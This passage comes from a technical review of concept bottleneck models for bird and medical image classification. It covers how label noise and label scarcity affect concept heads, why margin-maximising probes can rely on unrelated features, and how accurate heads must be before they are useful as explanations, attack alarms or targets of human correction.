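This has the same form as adversarial training, except that it changes the weights instead of the photograph. At 20% noise, it raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% and the accuracy of the susceptible concepts from 66.5% to 70.3%. In the second part, a person corrects the model's least certain concept predictions. Ten such corrections, combined with the first part, raised species accuracy to 85.1% at 20% noise but only to 12.4% at 40% noise.

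Penaloza and colleagues change the concept loss. For each photograph, their method draws a "yes" or "no" from the model's predicted probability and updates the model only if the draw differs from the recorded label. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded label, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the prediction with strength $1-p$, and the new loss with strength $(1-p)^2$ on average. Labels to which the model already gives a probability of about one half therefore have less effect, but a wrong label that contradicts a confident prediction still has almost its full effect.

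They prove that label noise changes the gradient of the new loss less than that of cross-entropy. Halving the cross-entropy loss would have the same effect, so the experiments are stronger evidence for the new loss than the proof is. In one experiment, they flipped between 10% and 40% of the bird labels, depending on how certain the annotator had been. The new loss raised concept AUC from 0.876 to 0.913 and species accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3%. Without added noise, it also helped on the birds but lowered concept AUC on a dataset of faces from 0.873 to 0.857.

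Even with the ordinary loss, species accuracy in that experiment was far higher than Park and colleagues found at 20% noise. Leakage may have kept it high, because Penaloza and colleagues trained concepts and output jointly. If so, that is another reason to judge the heads by concept accuracy rather than species accuracy.

Real labelling mistakes are often systematic, and more labels of the same kind don't correct them. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the usual bird labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, with the original annotations of individual photographs. The two agree in only about 82% of cases, and in about 84% where the annotator was most certain. Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, since only one person labelled each photograph. Some also comes from the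 species labels, which list a bird's legs as black even when grass hides them, if the species usually has black legs. A model can score 100% on these labels by recognising the species and looking up its attributes, so the 96.5% that Park and colleagues measured without noise doesn't show that their model could detect each attribute.

### How few labels can be enough

The smallest number of labels comes from a toy model. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, trained small networks to compress colours into four or five numbers and reconstruct them. They chose a direction $v$ for "red" in advance. For each example with the label "red", they added a penalty

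$$1 - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

which is zero when the activation $h$ points along $v$. Another penalty, which needs no labels, kept the activations of different colours apart. About 83 of the 96,064 training examples had the label, or 0.09%.

Removing the part of each activation that lay along $v$ tested whether the network had encoded red in the intended direction. The reconstruction error for pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, while the errors for lime and purple did not change. The network had therefore encoded red along $v$ without using that direction for lime or purple.

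This could be useful for concept heads, because a head with weights $u = v$ would need no refitting as long as the penalty kept the concept in place. Joint training might therefore need few labels. However, Fraser and Wielopolski didn't test adversarial retraining or measure the accuracy of a head. They also selected the best of 60 runs, although the average run was nearly as selective when they removed red in this way. Colours are easy to label, and the method is untested on transformers. The percentage also makes the requirement look smaller than it would be elsewhere, because random colours are easy to generate in large numbers. The same 83 labels would cover 0.7% of the bird photographs.

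Huang, Lai and Yue (2025), in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, kept about 93% of a joint bottleneck's species accuracy on real photographs with only 10% of the concept labels. Their method adds a penalty that encourages related internal filters to respond together. The result comes from single training runs. It is also weak evidence about the concept heads, because with fewer concept labels a joint bottleneck can behave more like an ordinary classifier and still identify species well through leakage.

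Results for concept accuracy are less encouraging. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) compared a standard bottleneck with one that also used prior guidance, on cancer scans with concept labels for 10% of the data. The standard bottleneck's concept AUC was 0.619 on breast masses, 0.650 on calcifications and 0.597 on lung nodules. The guided one reached 0.741, 0.787 and 0.642, respectively. Even with guidance, the heads would still be too inaccurate for most uses. A general vision-language model without any labels scored around 0.50, which is chance.

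A developer can also choose which labels to collect. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) starts with 40 annotated examples, then adds labels for the concepts where its statistical model's uncertainty is highest. Random selection also gave competitive results, so the benefit of careful selection may be small. For unlabelled images, *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) replaces missing labels with estimates based on similarity. These estimates may help in training, but they shouldn't be used to check the heads, because a head that made the same mistakes would look accurate.

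For heads on a fixed trunk, a few hundred to a thousand labels per concept seems a reasonable starting point. Duan used at most 1,000 labels for each language-model probe, and Laguna and colleagues also fitted their probes on a small validation set. Because fitting takes so few labels, checking the heads can take as many.

### What an accurate head shows

An accurate head can depend on features unrelated to its concept, even when the concept's own features would be enough. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this for linear probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest example.

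Suppose $h = (p, m)$, where $p$ encodes wing colour and $m$ encodes something about the species. The fitting set has four kinds of bird:

| Wing | $p$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly red | 1 | 1 |
| Very red | 3 | −1 |
| Slightly black | −1 | −1 |
| Very black | −3 | 1 |

A head that uses only $p$ and a head that uses $p + m$ both classify all of them correctly, but the first has a margin of 1 and the second has a margin of 1.41, so training leads to the second head. A new bird at $(0.8, -1)$ has a slightly red wing but $m = -1$. The first head correctly predicts "red wing", while the second gives −0.2 and predicts "black wing", an error the developer could not have foreseen from accuracy on the fitting set.

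The same problem affects a common test of whether the output uses a concept. The test removes the head's direction from $h$ and checks whether the output gets worse. In the example, removing it moves the slightly red bird from $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$. An output that used only $m$ would lose all the information it needs for that bird, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it had relied on wing colour. In experiments on text, Kumar, Tan and Sharma found that repeatedly removing a probe's directions also destroyed features the task needed, and destroyed more of them when the concept and the task were more strongly correlated.

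The developer can get better evidence by covering or recolouring the wing in the photograph and checking whether the head's score and the output change. When Saralajew and colleagues covered the relevant body parts in photographs given to a variant of the bottleneck that stores several numbers per concept, its concept scores barely changed. In one example from Huang and colleagues, covering the relevant regions raised some of the concept scores, and the model still classified the species correctly.

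### Accuracy for explanation, alarm and intervention

An explanation usually cites several concepts, so small error rates add up. If it cites five and each head is 90% accurate, with independent errors, all five predictions are right only 59% of the time. At 99% accuracy this rises to 95%. The heads also have to respond to the right part of the photograph. If the "red wing" head actually responds to any bird that looks like a cardinal, citing it doesn't explain why the classifier answered "cardinal".

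A head used as an alarm must have a very low false alarm rate, because most outputs are correct. Suppose an attack makes the output wrong on 1 photograph in 100, and the overseer investigates whenever a head contradicts the output. The next table is based on two optimistic assumptions, that the head is as accurate on attacked photographs as on others and that every wrong output conflicts with the true concept.

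| Head accuracy | False alarms per 10,000 photographs | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 990 | 90 | 8% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 100 | 91% |

Checking more heads makes this harder. With ten independent heads at 99% accuracy, at least one will be wrong on almost 10% of photographs. The overseer can require a larger contradiction before investigating, but will then miss more attacks. A head that is 90% accurate may be good enough for roughly describing a photograph, but it would be poor at detecting rare attacks.

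When a person intervenes on concept predictions, reliable uncertainty estimates help them find and correct the wrong ones, so those errors do less harm. With 20% label noise and no sharpness-aware training, Park and colleagues raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0% by correcting the ten most uncertain concepts, but only to 62.1% by correcting ten at random. After retraining, a developer should therefore check whether the uncertain predictions are still the ones most likely to be wrong.

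However, a correction is useful only if the concept score means the same thing in the model as it does to the person. Saralajew and colleagues point out that if the score for "curved beak" follows the species instead of the beak, the output learns to treat it as evidence about the species. Someone who looks at the beak and corrects the score then gives the output a value with a different meaning from the one it learned, so a correct label can lead to a wrong answer.
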